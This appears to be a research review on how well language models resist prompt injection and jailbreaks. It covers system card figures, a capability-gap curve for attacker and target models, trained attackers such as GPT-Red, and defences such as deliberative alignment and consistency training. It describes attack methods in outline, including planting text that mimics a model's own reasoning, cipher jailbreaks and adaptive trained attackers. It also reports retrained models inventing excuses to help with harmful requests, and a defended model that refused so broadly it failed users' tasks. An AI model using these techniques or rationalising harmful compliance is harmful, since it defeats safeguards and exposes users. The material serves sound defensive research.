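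The September card has more browser results, which don't continue the trend. Without added safeguards, attacks on Fable 5 succeeded in 6.04% of attempts, compared with 29.7% for Mythos 5 in July, although the two are the same underlying model. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 2.64% of attempts, or 29 times. Other models had taken over in 21 of those, which leaves eight successes against Fable 5.1 itself. By a rough calculation, attacks succeeded in about 0.9% of the attempts that it handled alone.

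Anthropic has since released Opus 5.5, which matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test, and Fable 5.2.

### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's newer models have improved on some tests but not others. According to VentureBeat, GPT-5.5 scored 0.963 on OpenAI's own test of resistance to known injections through connectors, which link a model to outside services, down from 0.998 for GPT-5.4-thinking. If the score is the share of attacks resisted, failures rose from 0.2% to 3.7%. On Gray Swan's benchmark in the July card, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly the same results, at 20.8% and 20.0% within 15 attempts.

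In INFUSE, attack success as scored by an AI judge fell from 26.3% for GPT-5 to 12.6% for GPT-5.4. The two models completed the same share of ordinary tasks, so greater competence at those tasks doesn't explain the drop. Attack success fell less, from 25.8% to 19.6%, when measured by automatic checks for concrete damage.

According to VentureBeat, Google claimed greater resistance for Gemini 3 but published no injection rate. In INFUSE, an outside test, attacks succeeded 17.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 41.9% against Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview. The newer model also completed more of the ordinary tasks, 92.5% compared with 67.5%. The models faced different numbers of attacks, but the gap is large, and its direction is the same under the automatic checks and the judge.

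On Gray Swan's September benchmark, attacks on Anthropic's Fable 5.1 succeeded within 15 attempts 1.0% of the time. The rate was 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most robust model from outside Anthropic, and between 24% and 53% for most of the others. All of these models ran with thinking on. The comparison may understate Anthropic's lead, because the competitors' public services may have included safeguards against injection, while Anthropic left its own out.

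### Better reasoning, more training or older attacks

The best evidence in this section that general ability improves robustness comes from three versions of GPT-5.6. On Gray Swan's July benchmark, prompt injections succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time against Sol, the most capable version, 30.4% against Terra and 43.9% against Luna. The versions belong to one generation and may have had similar safety training, so capability is a plausible cause of the difference. But OpenAI could also have trained Sol more heavily against attacks.

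The Claude results don't follow the same pattern. In the July card, Sonnet 5 was more robust in the browser and in coding than Opus 5 and Mythos 5, which are more capable models. On the Gray Swan benchmark, Sonnet 5 was the least robust of the three. If general ability were the main source of their robustness, the models' ranking should depend much less on the test.

Longer reasoning also can't explain most of the early browser gains. From Sonnet 4.6 to Opus 4.8, attack success fell from 47.3% to 17.8% with thinking off, a larger drop than with thinking on. Greater ability could still have contributed, since a more capable model might judge an instruction better even without writing out its reasoning.

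Targeted training fits the uneven results better, since a developer can strengthen a model in one setting and neglect another. Refusal of malicious requests is also uneven. On 112 harmful computer-use tasks that Anthropic kept unchanged from May to September, the refusal rate was 89.3% for Opus 4.7, 81.7% for Opus 4.8 and 93.8% for Opus 5. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 was more willing to start a task without examining its purpose, which can happen without any loss of ability. However, Anthropic doesn't publish how much training each model received against each type of attack, so the case for targeted training rests partly on ruling out other explanations.

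Old attacks can produce a similar pattern. Gray Swan trained the first coding version of Shade described in these cards on earlier Claude models, so it may fit their weaknesses better than those of newer models. In July, this attacker had a success rate of 7.03% against Opus 4.8 and 0.56% against Opus 5, which made Opus 5 look more than 12 times as robust.

The stronger Shade attacker in the September card removes almost all of that advantage. The card gives no separate result for Opus 4.8, but Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1. Overall, 56.87% of attacks succeeded, all of them through Opus 4.8's answers, so attacks that reached Opus 4.8 must have succeeded about 89% of the time.

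Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 90.93% of the time overall. Some of its requests also went to Opus 4.8, but that can't explain the high rate. If 57% of requests went to Opus 4.8, as in the test with the older attacker, and all of those attacks succeeded, attacks on Opus 5 itself would still have succeeded at least 79% of the time. At least in coding, most of the improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 apparently depended on the older attacker.

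Fable 5.1 may be an exception. The stronger attacker failed on all 2,826 requests that the cybersecurity filter let through to the model, but the filter may have diverted the most dangerous attacks. Running the attacker against Fable 5.1 with the filter off would show whether the model itself is that robust.

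## Allowing for attackers who also become more capable

Gray Swan's stronger attacker erased most of the apparent coding improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, even though neither model had become weaker. The same thing happens on a larger scale as AI advances, because attackers can use new models too. Running last year's attacker against this year's model shows whether the model can now resist that attacker, but it is weak evidence of how the model will do against upgraded attackers. The problem is worse for open-weight models, because a released copy stays the same while the models available to attack it keep improving.

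### Varying both sides at once

*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov et al., 2025) measured attackers and targets together. (Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone else does.) In more than 500 pairings, one language model tried to jailbreak another, using four methods that imitate how a person would write and revise an attack. Three of the four are the repeated rewriting, tree search and one-shot persuasion that Franco used on Claude. The paper came out in May 2025 and was revised in February 2026, so most of the models are now old.

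More capable models were better attackers and were also harder to jailbreak. Attacks succeeded much less often once the target was more capable than the attacker. Attackers with higher scores on the social science questions in MMLU-Pro also tended to succeed more often, which suggests that understanding people matters more for jailbreaking than knowledge of a subject like chemistry. Panfilov and colleagues conclude that developers should measure and control how persuasive and manipulative their models are.

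### The capability-gap curve

Benchmark scores and attack success rates both lie between 0 and 1, and a straight line drawn through them would soon predict success rates above 100% or below zero. The usual remedy is to convert both to log odds:

$$\operatorname{logit}(x)=\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

A model that scores 0.80 gets four answers right for each one it gets wrong, so its odds are 4. A score of 0.90 gives odds of 9, and a score of 0.95 gives odds of 19. The 0.05 increase from 0.90 to 0.95 halves the errors and more than doubles the odds.

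Now take a single target and vary the attacker. Let $c_A$ be the attacker's benchmark score, $c_T$ the target's score, and $S$ the attack success rate. If the log odds of success rise in a straight line with the attacker's log odds, then

$$\operatorname{logit}(S)=k\,\operatorname{logit}(c_A)+b_T,$$

where $k$ is the slope and $b_T$ is a constant for that target. Next, assume that a more capable target lowers success at the same rate as a more capable attacker raises it, so that $b_T=b-k\,\operatorname{logit}(c_T)$. Substituting this gives the curve:

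$$\operatorname{logit}(S)=k\delta+b,\qquad \delta=\operatorname{logit}(c_A)-\operatorname{logit}(c_T)$$

The capability gap $\delta$ is zero when the two models have the same score, and negative when the target scores higher. Without the logarithms, the odds of success are $e^{b}$ times the $k$-th power of the ratio of the attacker's odds to the target's.

The median values are $k=1.73$ and $b=-0.79$. Against an equally capable target, the odds of success are $e^{-0.79}\approx0.45$, or a success rate of about 31%. If the attacker's capability stays the same, each doubling of the target's odds on the benchmark divides the odds of a successful attack by $2^{1.73}$, or about 3.3. The table applies the formula to three scores.

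| Attacker's score | Target scores 0.80 | Target scores 0.90 | Target scores 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 31% | 10% | 3% |
| 0.90 | 65% | 31% | 11% |
| 0.95 | 87% | 62% | 31% |

A developer who keeps testing with the attacker from the first row will see the attack success rate fall from 31% to 3% over two generations and may report a tenfold improvement. If attackers improve from 0.80 to 0.95 over the same period, the success rate is again 31%. Anyone still running the old target (score 0.80) then faces a success rate of 87%.

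The curve in this formula is S-shaped and steep near equality, but it has no threshold there. Success reaches 50% only when the attacker's odds are about 1.6 times the target's.

The constant 31% along the diagonal also follows from the assumption that both sides have the same $k$, and is not an experimental finding. If the target's log odds instead had a weight of 2.0 and the attacker's a weight of 1.73, success would fall from 31% to 23% as both sides rose from 0.80 to 0.95, and would keep falling as long as they rose together. With the weights swapped, success would rise. A modest difference in the weights would decide which side wins in the long run, much as the compute slope does in the classifier experiments, where Howe and colleagues found that attack outpaced adversarial training at every model size.

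The evidence is stronger for the attacker's half of the curve. Testing different attackers against the same target holds the target's safety training constant, so differences in success come from the attackers. Comparing targets is less reliable because, as in every comparison between developers, models with higher scores may also have had more safety training.

### The early Llama models

Four early Llama models from Meta were far more robust than the curve predicts for their capability. Panfilov and colleagues tentatively attribute this to heavy safety training. Later Llama models fit the curve.

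In the formula, a target's general ability affects $\delta$, while safety training beyond the usual amount lowers $b$. Suppose, as an invented example, that heavy training lowers $b$ from −0.79 to −3 for a target that scores 0.80. The success rate of an attacker with the same score would drop from 31% to under 5%. Getting the same protection from ability alone would require a target score of about 0.93. But heavy training only shifts the curve, so a more capable attacker still succeeds more often. An attacker that scores 0.95 would succeed 42% of the time, compared with 87% against the same target with ordinary training.

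The protection a target gets from general ability would therefore shrink as attackers catch up, even if the target doesn't change, because it depends on the target's lead over the attacker. The extra protection from targeted training doesn't depend on that lead, at least against the methods in the experiment, but it applies only to the model that was trained. The later Llama models were more capable than the early ones but lacked their exceptional resistance, so a developer apparently has to repeat the training for each release.

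That reading relies heavily on four models and a tentative explanation. A model that refuses anything faintly suspicious would also fall far below the curve, and its developer might later relax it on purpose because customers find it annoying. In that case, the developer gave up some caution to make the later models more useful, rather than the models failing to inherit a skill.

The trend doesn't measure reasoning alone either. MMLU-Pro tests knowledge as well as reasoning, and the targets on the trend also had safety training. The exceptions show that training can move a model far from where its score would put it, but they don't show how much of the ordinary trend is also due to training.

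### Will people stop being able to break models?

Panfilov and colleagues forecast from the curve that attackers of fixed ability, such as humans, may become ineffective against future models. With the median values, an attacker who starts out as capable as the target succeeds 31% of the time. If each new generation of target doubles its odds on the benchmark, the attacker's success rate falls to 12%, then 4%, then 1.2%.

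Some evidence suggests that newer systems are harder to break. The UK AI Security Institute's experts took far longer to break one system than another released six months earlier. But they broke every system they tested, and some of the extra time was due to filters, which the curve doesn't cover. In Anthropic's one-week contest with live attackers, Opus 4.8 was less robust than its predecessor, Opus 4.7.

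The forecast has to rate human attackers on a scale built for models, and it isn't obvious where they belong. The scale uses benchmark scores as a proxy for skill at attacking, but two people with the same exam score can differ enormously in how well they manipulate a chatbot, and the best jailbreakers have years of practice that no exam measures. People also outdid the automated search in the contest on published defences, which is hard to reconcile with treating human attackers as weak models.

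The scale also becomes unreliable near the top, where future models will be. For an attacker at 0.80 and a target at 0.95, the formula predicts 3.0%. If the target's true score is 0.94, the prediction rises to 4.1%, and if it is 0.96, the prediction falls to 2.0%. A few faulty benchmark questions could shift a score by 0.01. Once most models get nearly everything right, their scores will be almost the same even if their abilities differ a great deal.

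The four methods are also a narrow sample. In all of them, the attacker writes ordinary prose and uses a strategy known in advance, but people also invent strategies. A curve fitted to existing methods can predict how much better those methods will work for more capable attackers, but not when a new one will appear.

Finally, people who use the newest model to draft, test and revise attacks will improve whenever the model does. The forecast is therefore most believable for someone working alone with familiar tricks, and much less so for an expert with good AI tools.

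### Skill at attacking is not the same as general ability

Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, found that models with high benchmark scores are not reliably strong attackers. They gave four reasoning models written instructions to jailbreak a target, then let each conduct a ten-turn conversation without further help. The experiment used nine targets and 70 harmful requests. Three AI judges scored the replies, and an attack counted as a success only if it drew a reply with the maximum harm score, meaning detailed guidance that a layperson could follow.

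DeepSeek-R1 got such a reply from at least one target on 63 of the 70 requests, Grok 3 Mini on 61, Gemini 2.5 Flash on 50 and Qwen3 235B on only 9. Qwen tended to announce its tactics to the target, and it sometimes confused its role and began to defend the target against the jailbreak. These faults, rather than a lack of knowledge, held it back, and neither would lower its exam score much. Persistence also mattered. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini usually stopped once the target had complied, and DeepSeek-R1 sometimes refused to go on, while Grok kept asking for more.

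The targets varied just as much. Across all four attackers, Claude 4 Sonnet gave a maximum-harm reply to 2 of the 70 requests, Llama 3.1 70B to 23, and DeepSeek-V3, which is newer and much larger than that Llama model, to 63. When the targets received the requests directly, with no surrounding conversation, even DeepSeek-V3 gave such a reply to only 3. Testing with direct requests alone would therefore have shown almost no difference between the most and least robust targets.

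Developers, and attackers with enough computing power, can also train a model specifically to attack. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) starts with an ordinary safety-trained model and uses reinforcement learning to improve its attacks. The model also got better at attacks with goals it hadn't trained on. This training probably wouldn't raise its score on a knowledge test, so its position on the capability-gap curve would probably stay the same even though its attacks had improved.

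### GPT-Red

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest experiment with a trained attacker, which was run at OpenAI. The attacker learned by playing against a varied group of defender models that were also learning. The training used about as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning runs, and the researchers call it the largest documented safety training run.

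In each round of this training, the software picks a task for the defender, a place where the attacker may tamper with it, and a harmful goal, such as leaking (simulated) private data. The attacker can change only one tool result or a few unprivileged files. It tries out drafts on the defender, often sees exactly how the defender responded, and submits a final version. It earns a reward if the attack works and stays within these limits. The defender earns its reward for resisting the attack and also for finishing the user's task, so it can't win by refusing to do anything.

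GPT-Red reliably broke OpenAI's models up to GPT-5.5. Wallace and colleagues also ran it on scenarios from the public injection contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed. GPT-5.5 roughly matched the human participants when it had to write a single attack without testing it, and did better when it could query the target. GPT-Red succeeded in far more scenarios than GPT-5.5 did in either setup. It also handled goals, software and target models that had not appeared in its training.

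This supports half of the forecast about people, because trained AI attackers have overtaken human ones, at least on these injection tasks. But people could fall behind machines without becoming any worse at breaking models.

In a separate test, an untrained attacker model made either independent attempts or the same number of attempts in sequence, reading each result before writing the next. The sequential attempts worked better, and their advantage grew with the number of queries. So attackers, like defenders, can benefit from more reasoning.

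One of GPT-Red's attacks targeted the defender's reasoning. It planted text that looked like the defender's own earlier thoughts, including a rule that didn't exist, and the defender went along with it. Even a model that normally ignores instructions from web pages can fail if it mistakes part of a page for its own conclusions. Longer reasoning wouldn't obviously help, because the model would still be reasoning from the planted text.

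OpenAI then used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6, and had used weaker versions on each production model since GPT-5.2. This is close to what Nasr and colleagues had asked for, which was to generate new attacks against the current model instead of relying on a fixed collection. Wallace and colleagues call GPT-5.6 OpenAI's most robust model against injections so far, but say the problem is far from solved.

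Outside tests are less encouraging. On Gray Swan's July benchmark, injections succeeded almost as often against GPT-5.6 Sol as against GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 had already trained against GPT-Red's predecessors, so the comparison covers only the latest round of training, but the small improvement is still disappointing. Yin and colleagues also trained a new attacker against GPT-5.6-Terra, and it succeeded in more than 40% of their scenarios. If Terra had the same adversarial training as the rest of GPT-5.6, then that training failed to stop a newly trained attacker, as happened with KataGo.

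These tests show that it is unsafe to assume that attackers' capabilities will stay the same. But none of them varies a target's general ability while holding its safety training fixed, so they can't show whether GPT-5.6's reasoning or its safety training contributed more to its robustness.

### Weak attackers still get something

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, covers the opposite case for Claude, in which the attacker is clearly the weaker model. The attackers were open models with 27 to 32 billion parameters, running on local hardware without a human expert. Tree search succeeded on 8.5% of requests to Opus 4.8. On the median curve, that rate corresponds to a target whose benchmark odds are about 2.5 times the attacker's, for example with scores of 0.91 and 0.80. The comparison is rough,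 because the study used its own requests and a strict panel of judges, and it doesn't give benchmark scores for the models.

A model can have a low average attack success rate and still be barely defended in one category. Against Fable 5.1, a single persuasive prompt worked on 45.6% of requests in the psychological manipulation subcategory, compared with 7.6% overall. On the median curve, a success rate of 45.6% would require an attacker more capable than the target, but the attacker was a 27-billion-parameter model, which certainly isn't more capable than Fable 5.1. A more natural explanation is that $b$ differs between subjects because developers concentrate their training on some kinds of harm. Opus 4.8's weak spots were mostly in technical requests such as exploit development, where attacks on both Fable models had success rates near zero.

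So a single capability gap between attacker and target can't describe how vulnerable a model is, because a much less capable attacker can still do well by choosing the right thing to ask about.

### A successful jailbreak yields more from a better model

Attack success rates measure how often a model fails, but not how much an attacker gains from each failure, which has also been rising.

Jailbreaks often make a model worse at its work. If an attacker disguises a question in a cipher, for example, the model has to decode the question, answer it and encode the reply, and it can go wrong at every stage. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, measured this loss, known as the jailbreak tax, on Claude models from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6. They applied 28 jailbreaks, 19 of them based on ciphers, to five sets of multiple-choice questions, mainly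 in biology. If $A_0$ is the model's accuracy without a jailbreak and $A_J$ its accuracy with one, the relative loss is

$$d=\frac{A_0-A_J}{A_0}.$$

Haiku 4.5, the least capable model, lost 33.1% on average, and between 30% and 40% on each question set. Opus 4.6 at its highest thinking effort lost 7.7% on average, and between 0% and 25% depending on the set. Even when jailbroken, it did better on all five sets than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak.

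Much of the difference comes from decoding. Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not, and extended thinking further reduced Opus 4.6's losses. The same general ability that may help a model recognize an attack also makes it more useful to the attacker if the attack succeeds.

A crude measure of what an attacker gains per request multiplies the chance of success by the accuracy that survives:

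$$U=S\,A_0\,(1-d)$$

Haiku keeps about 67% of its accuracy and Opus about 92%. Attack success would have to be roughly 28% lower for Opus to offset its smaller loss of accuracy, and lower still to offset its greater baseline knowledge. A developer can therefore report fewer successful jailbreaks for a new model while the expected harm stays the same or grows.

The best attacks barely reduce the accuracy of a model's answers. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack on the filters around a model, got 92% to 100% of harmful biology requests past Anthropic's filter, though the test had only 25 of them. It reduced the accuracy of Opus 4.6 at full thinking effort by 2%. Zhu and colleagues also found that attacks that fool the filter more thoroughly don't do more damage to the answers. They advise developers not to count on jailbreaks making answers less accurate (the "jailbreak tax") when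 arguing that a model is safe to release.

Multiple-choice questions are a limited stand-in for dangerous work. The experimenters also reported the best of ten ways of prompting each jailbroken model, and a real attacker couldn't choose so well without the answer key. Across the models, losses averaged 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, which needs more reasoning, compared with 12.0% on a biology set that mostly tests recall. In a preliminary experiment with a longer agentic task, a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals lost 40% under some of the same jailbreaks. The tax may still give defenders some protection on tasks of that kind, but Zhu and colleagues have only this one early result for it.

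## Combining the two and checking them after retraining

If a jailbroken model keeps most of its ability, developers can't rely on successful attacks being harmless and have to make them rarer. The obvious way is to combine general reasoning with targeted training by training the model to reason about its rules. This helps in the long run only if the protection lasts through the next round of training.

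### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes the best-known method of this kind, which the company used on its o-series reasoning models. In earlier safety training, developers used written policies only to decide which answers to reward, so the model had to guess the rules from examples. Deliberative alignment teaches it the text of the rules, in four steps:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
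2. It gives the model safety-related prompts together with the relevant policy, and collects replies whose reasoning cites that policy. A judge model that can read the policy filters out the bad ones.
3. It deletes the policy from the prompts and trains the model on these replies. The model now has to produce the same reasoning from memory, so it learns what the policy says.
4. In reinforcement learning, the model answers further prompts and the same judge scores the answers.

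People write the policies, but nobody has to write or label the answers.

Zaremba and colleagues listed four conditions for reasoning to protect a model. Deliberative alignment helps with two of them, since the model learns the rules and practises applying them to new cases, but it doesn't make a vague policy clearer.

In OpenAI's example, a user uses a simple cipher to hide a request for help evading the police. o1 decodes the request, identifies the disguise as a trick, recalls the rule against assisting wrongdoing, and refuses.

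In December 2024, OpenAI reported that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and wrongly refused fewer harmless requests. It also reported that o1's safety training generalised strongly to unfamiliar situations. But o1 differed from the other models in its reasoning as well as its safety training, so the comparison can't show how much the new safety training contributed.

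The attacks were also old, designed against models without this training. The blogger thezvi, who pointed this out in *On Deliberative Alignment*, expected new jailbreaks aimed at o1's reasoning.

Later results support that warning. OpenAI also trained GPT-OSS-20B to reason about safety rules, and longer reasoning almost completely stopped the fixed jailbreak in *Safety Paradox*. When another group trained an attacker against the model, the attacker succeeded on 94% of requests within 40 attempts, compared with only 12.2% for fixed jailbreaks in the same study. The number of attempts explains some of the gap, but the model's reasoning about safety rules didn't stop an attacker that could adapt to it.

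Smaller developers often use a cheaper version, in which a strong reasoning model (the teacher) writes the policy-based reasoning and a weaker model (the student) trains on it. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) reports that students remained less safe than their teachers, however capable the teacher was, and traces the remaining unsafe behaviour to the student's original model. If so, the training added new reasoning without removing the student's older tendencies, and later training could bring them out again.

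### Consistency training

Consistency training teaches the model to respond to an attacked prompt as it would to the clean version, without teaching it any rules. In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) compared two variants on five open reasoning models.

For prompt injection, the clean prompt contains the user's task and data, and the attacked prompt adds a planted instruction. For jailbreaks, the clean prompt is a plainly harmful request, and the attacked prompt is the same request in disguise. The jailbreak training therefore depends on the model already refusing the plain request. If the model complies, consistency training teaches it to comply with the disguised version too.

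The output-level variant records the original model's reasoning and answer to the clean prompt, then trains the model to produce them when it sees the attacked prompt. The activation-level variant ignores the text and compares the model's internal state just before it starts to reason. It minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{\ell}\sum_{t}\big\|h(x')[\ell,t]-h_0(x)[\ell,t]\big\|^2,$$

where $x$ is the clean prompt and $x'$ the attacked one. The term $h_0(x)[\ell,t]$ is the original model's activation at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, and $h(x')[\ell,t]$ is the corresponding activation in the model being trained. The sum covers only the tokens that both prompts share at the end, usually about six formatting tokens that mark where the user's message stops and the reply begins. The cost of each training example therefore doesn't grow with the length of the model's reasoning, which can run to thousands of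 tokens.

Both variants used the same small data sets. The injection defence needed 500 attacked pairs and 500 ordinary prompts, and the jailbreak defence needed about 100 of each.

Shah and colleagues then trained a new attacker from scratch against each version of each model. The injection figures below are the share of tasks broken within eight attempts, and the jailbreak figures are the share of requests broken within 40 attempts.

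| Model | Injection: undefended | Injection: output-level | Injection: activation-level | Jailbreak: undefended | Jailbreak: output-level | Jailbreak: activation-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100% | 80.6% | 63.0% | 100% | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.3% | 94.4% | 59.3% | 100% | 30% | 0% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 90.9% | 42.6% | 49.5% | 97% | 15% | 0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 100% | 57.4% | 37.0% | 94% | 1% | 1% |
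| Gemma-4-E4B | 100% | 98.1% | 96.3% | 88% | 57% | 33% |

The jailbreak results are impressive, especially for so little training data. The injection results are much weaker, and neither variant protected Gemma. Testing only with fixed attacks would not have revealed this weakness, because on the same benchmark fixed injections succeeded only 2.5% of the time against Qwen3-8B with output-level training, and 3.1% against Gemma.

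The attackers were also small models, with 1.5 billion parameters for injection and 7 billion for jailbreaks. The injections only tried to make the model begin its reply with a particular word, in a single exchange without tools. A stronger attacker might do better, and the results may not carry over to agents.

A model can also have a low attack success rate because it has stopped being useful. Output-level training gave Phi-4-reasoning the better injection score of the two variants, but the model's accuracy on one set of ordinary tasks fell from 69.6% to 6.7%. With activation-level training, GPT-OSS-20B resisted all eight injections on 63.0% of tasks, but it completed the user's task at least once without being hijacked on only 39.8%. On at least 23% of tasks, then, it resisted every injection but never did what the user had asked. The output-level version reached 68.5% on the same completion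 measure, although more attacks succeeded against it.

The jailbreak defence also lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 2.7 to 7.9 points with activation-level training and by 0.4 to 2.4 points with output-level training. MMLU doesn't measure wrongful refusals, so a developer would have to test for those separately.

Shah and colleagues tested the two variants by replacing the defended model's reasoning with reasoning in favour of helping, taken from the undefended model. All five models still refused at least 98% of the time after activation-level training, but most of them often followed the substituted reasoning after output-level training. The activation-level defence apparently triggers refusal before reasoning starts, so its robustness is almost entirely trained in.

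With deliberative alignment, a model makes its decision while reasoning, so it can weigh an unfamiliar case, but an attacker can also interfere with that reasoning. GPT-Red, for example, planted text that looked like the defender's own thoughts. The two methods therefore have different weak points, which is a reason to combine them. Shah and colleagues suggest combining activation-level training with methods that train the output, but it is still an open question whether the protections would add up or interfere with each other.

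### Harmless training that weakens refusals

Developers often retrain models to make them better at mathematics, code or a customer's work. This can weaken refusals even when none of the new data is harmful.

Yong and Bach (2026), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, tested nine open models that had received extra reasoning training, mostly on mathematics, science or code. They used 313 plainly harmful requests with no jailbreak. The original models gave harmful answers less than 5% of the time, and the retrained ones 60% to 95% of the time. An answer counted as harmful if it gave even one useful detail or some vague guidance, but the same strict standard applied before and after retraining.

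The retrained models could still recognise harmful requests. When Yong and Bach asked three of them whether the requests were safe, 95% to 99% of the answers were correct. But the models often generated justifications for helping. A model would write that a request was illegal, then add that the user might be a security professional or a novelist, although nothing in the prompt suggested this. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking and found it in 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, so it only partly explains why the models complied.

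They also tested whether these excuses affect the model or merely accompany a decision it has already made. Whenever an excuse appeared, they regenerated the sentence until it no longer contained one. The original sentences shifted the model's internal state towards compliance and made the request register as less harmful, while the replacements had almost no effect.

This is evidence against the idea that general reasoning protects a model by itself. These models had become better at reasoning and could still identify harmful requests, but their reasoning contained justifications for helping with them.

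*What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, a study of 32 open models by Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) at Huawei, found a similar problem in models trained to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. An attack that adds misleading reasoning to the end of a harmful request succeeded against a 70-billion-parameter Llama model 7.9% of the time before this training and 58.6% after it. But the same kind of training made Qwen3-8B more resistant to the attack.

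Their scoring may exaggerate the damage. They counted a reply as unsafe if either the reasoning or the answer contained something harmful, so a model that writes out its reasoning can fail in either part.

### Does reinforcement learning avoid the problem?

The type of retraining appears to matter. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it writes its own answers and earns a reward when a program confirms they are correct. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after each type of training on five sets of harmful requests. On average, supervised fine-tuning raised the share of harmful replies by 24.8 percentage points, while reinforcement learning lowered it by 3.2.

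They also offer a theoretical reason. Suppose that a model can respond to a prompt with different lines of reasoning $r$, which have probabilities $p_0(r)$ before training. Let $g(r)$ be the chance that a line of reasoning earns the reward, and let $\beta$ be the strength of a penalty for moving away from the original model. The ideal result of the training is

$$p(r)=\frac{p_0(r)\,e^{g(r)/\beta}}{\sum_{r'}p_0(r')\,e^{g(r')/\beta}}.$$

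Suppose a model refuses a harmful request 90% of the time before training. If the lines of reasoning that lead to refusal and to compliance have the same weight $e^{g(r)/\beta}$, the model still complies 10% of the time after training. If those that lead to compliance have twice the weight, the rate rises to $0.2/1.1$, or about 18%. Safety therefore stays the same as long as the reward is unrelated to whether a reply is safe.

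A reward for correct arithmetic seems to meet that condition, because it never applies to harmful requests. But the formula treats each prompt separately, while a real model uses the same weights for all prompts. Training on arithmetic can therefore change how the model responds to harmful requests, and the proof doesn't rule this out.

The detailed results are also less reassuring than the average. On the largest set, with 1,000 requests, harmful replies changed as follows:

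| Starting model | Training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B chat | Reinforcement learning on code | 14.3% | 14.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B chat | Reinforcement learning on maths | 14.3% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B chat | Reinforcement learning on maths | 9.9% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, specialised in maths | Reinforcement learning on maths, two versions | 62.6% | 52.6% and 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B chat | Supervised fine-tuning, two versions | 9.9% | 27.5% and 50.3% |

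Reinforcement learning did far less damage than supervised fine-tuning, but it still made all three chat models slightly or moderately worse. The 32-billion-parameter one worsened by about four standard errors. The favourable average depends heavily on the maths model, which rarely refused requests even before this training.

Yong and Bach's results conflict with this more directly. According to their main text, two of their models were retrained with only reinforcement learning, and both became much more compliant. Nemotron is a weak counterexample because, as a footnote explains, its developers started from a model that had already learned to reason by imitation. The other model, a version of Qwen3-14B, is harder to dismiss. The two studies used different requests, graders and starting models, and Cho and colleagues also stopped training early. Nobody has varied these one at a time, so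 the safest reading is that reinforcement learning usually erodes refusals less, but developers still have to check refusals after retraining.

### Restoring refusals with a little safety data

In the most useful controlled experiment on repair, Yong and Bach retrained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same 1,000 science and maths problems as before, but added different amounts of safety data. Each added example showed reasoning from a written usage policy to a suitable answer, much as in deliberative alignment. Fifty examples, about 5% of the mix, were enough to raise the refusal rate above 95% without lowering maths and science scores.

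About 37% of the model's safe replies still contained an excuse in the reasoning, but the model refused anyway. This is fine if users see only the answer, but more concerning if they can read the reasoning or if further training makes the model slightly more compliant.

The developer needs to add this data during retraining, since that is what the experiment tested. The experiment doesn't show that fifty examples would repair a model after retraining, or that they would restore resistance to an adaptive attacker.

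Safety training can also reduce reasoning ability, though apparently not by much. In *Beyond SFT* (2025), supervised safety training lowered accuracy on the GPQA Diamond science test from 49.24% to 47.54%, while safety training by reinforcement learning left it nearly unchanged at 49.68%. The test has only 198 questions, so the drop from supervised training is three or four questions.

These retraining experiments all measure refusals of harmful requests. Resistance to prompt injection could erode differently, because it depends on distinguishing instructions from data rather than on recognising harm. Shah and colleagues say it is unclear how their defended models would behave after further fine-tuning, so developers can't assume that an injection defence will work as well after retraining as it did before.

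### Choosing which defence to pay for

The choice depends on how clear the rules are, how strange the inputs are, and what attackers can see or write.

| Situation | Where to spend first | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The rule is clear and the input is readable | State the rule in the prompt and allow more thinking | Delay and tokens on every request |
| The rule is clear but the input is strange, such as an altered image | Adversarial training, then more thinking | Training compute, again for each new model |
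| The rule is ambiguous | Rewrite the rule, then train the model to reason about it | Expert time and wrongly refused requests |
| Outsiders can read or tamper with the reasoning | Hide the reasoning, or train the model to refuse before it starts | Some loss of general ability |

More reasoning is the easiest defence to try because it needs no training, but it can make an agent less robust. When some agents reasoned, planted instructions that imitate the user succeeded against them more often. A developer should compare attack success at low and high reasoning effort before paying for the extra tokens.

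Strange inputs call for training first, since longer reasoning helped most in the image experiments when the model already had adversarial training.

When the rule is ambiguous, the developer should clarify it first. Experts can collect borderline requests, agree on the right answers and write down why. Training on an unclear policy may just teach the model to refuse any borderline request, so the developer also needs a set of harmless requests that look suspicious.

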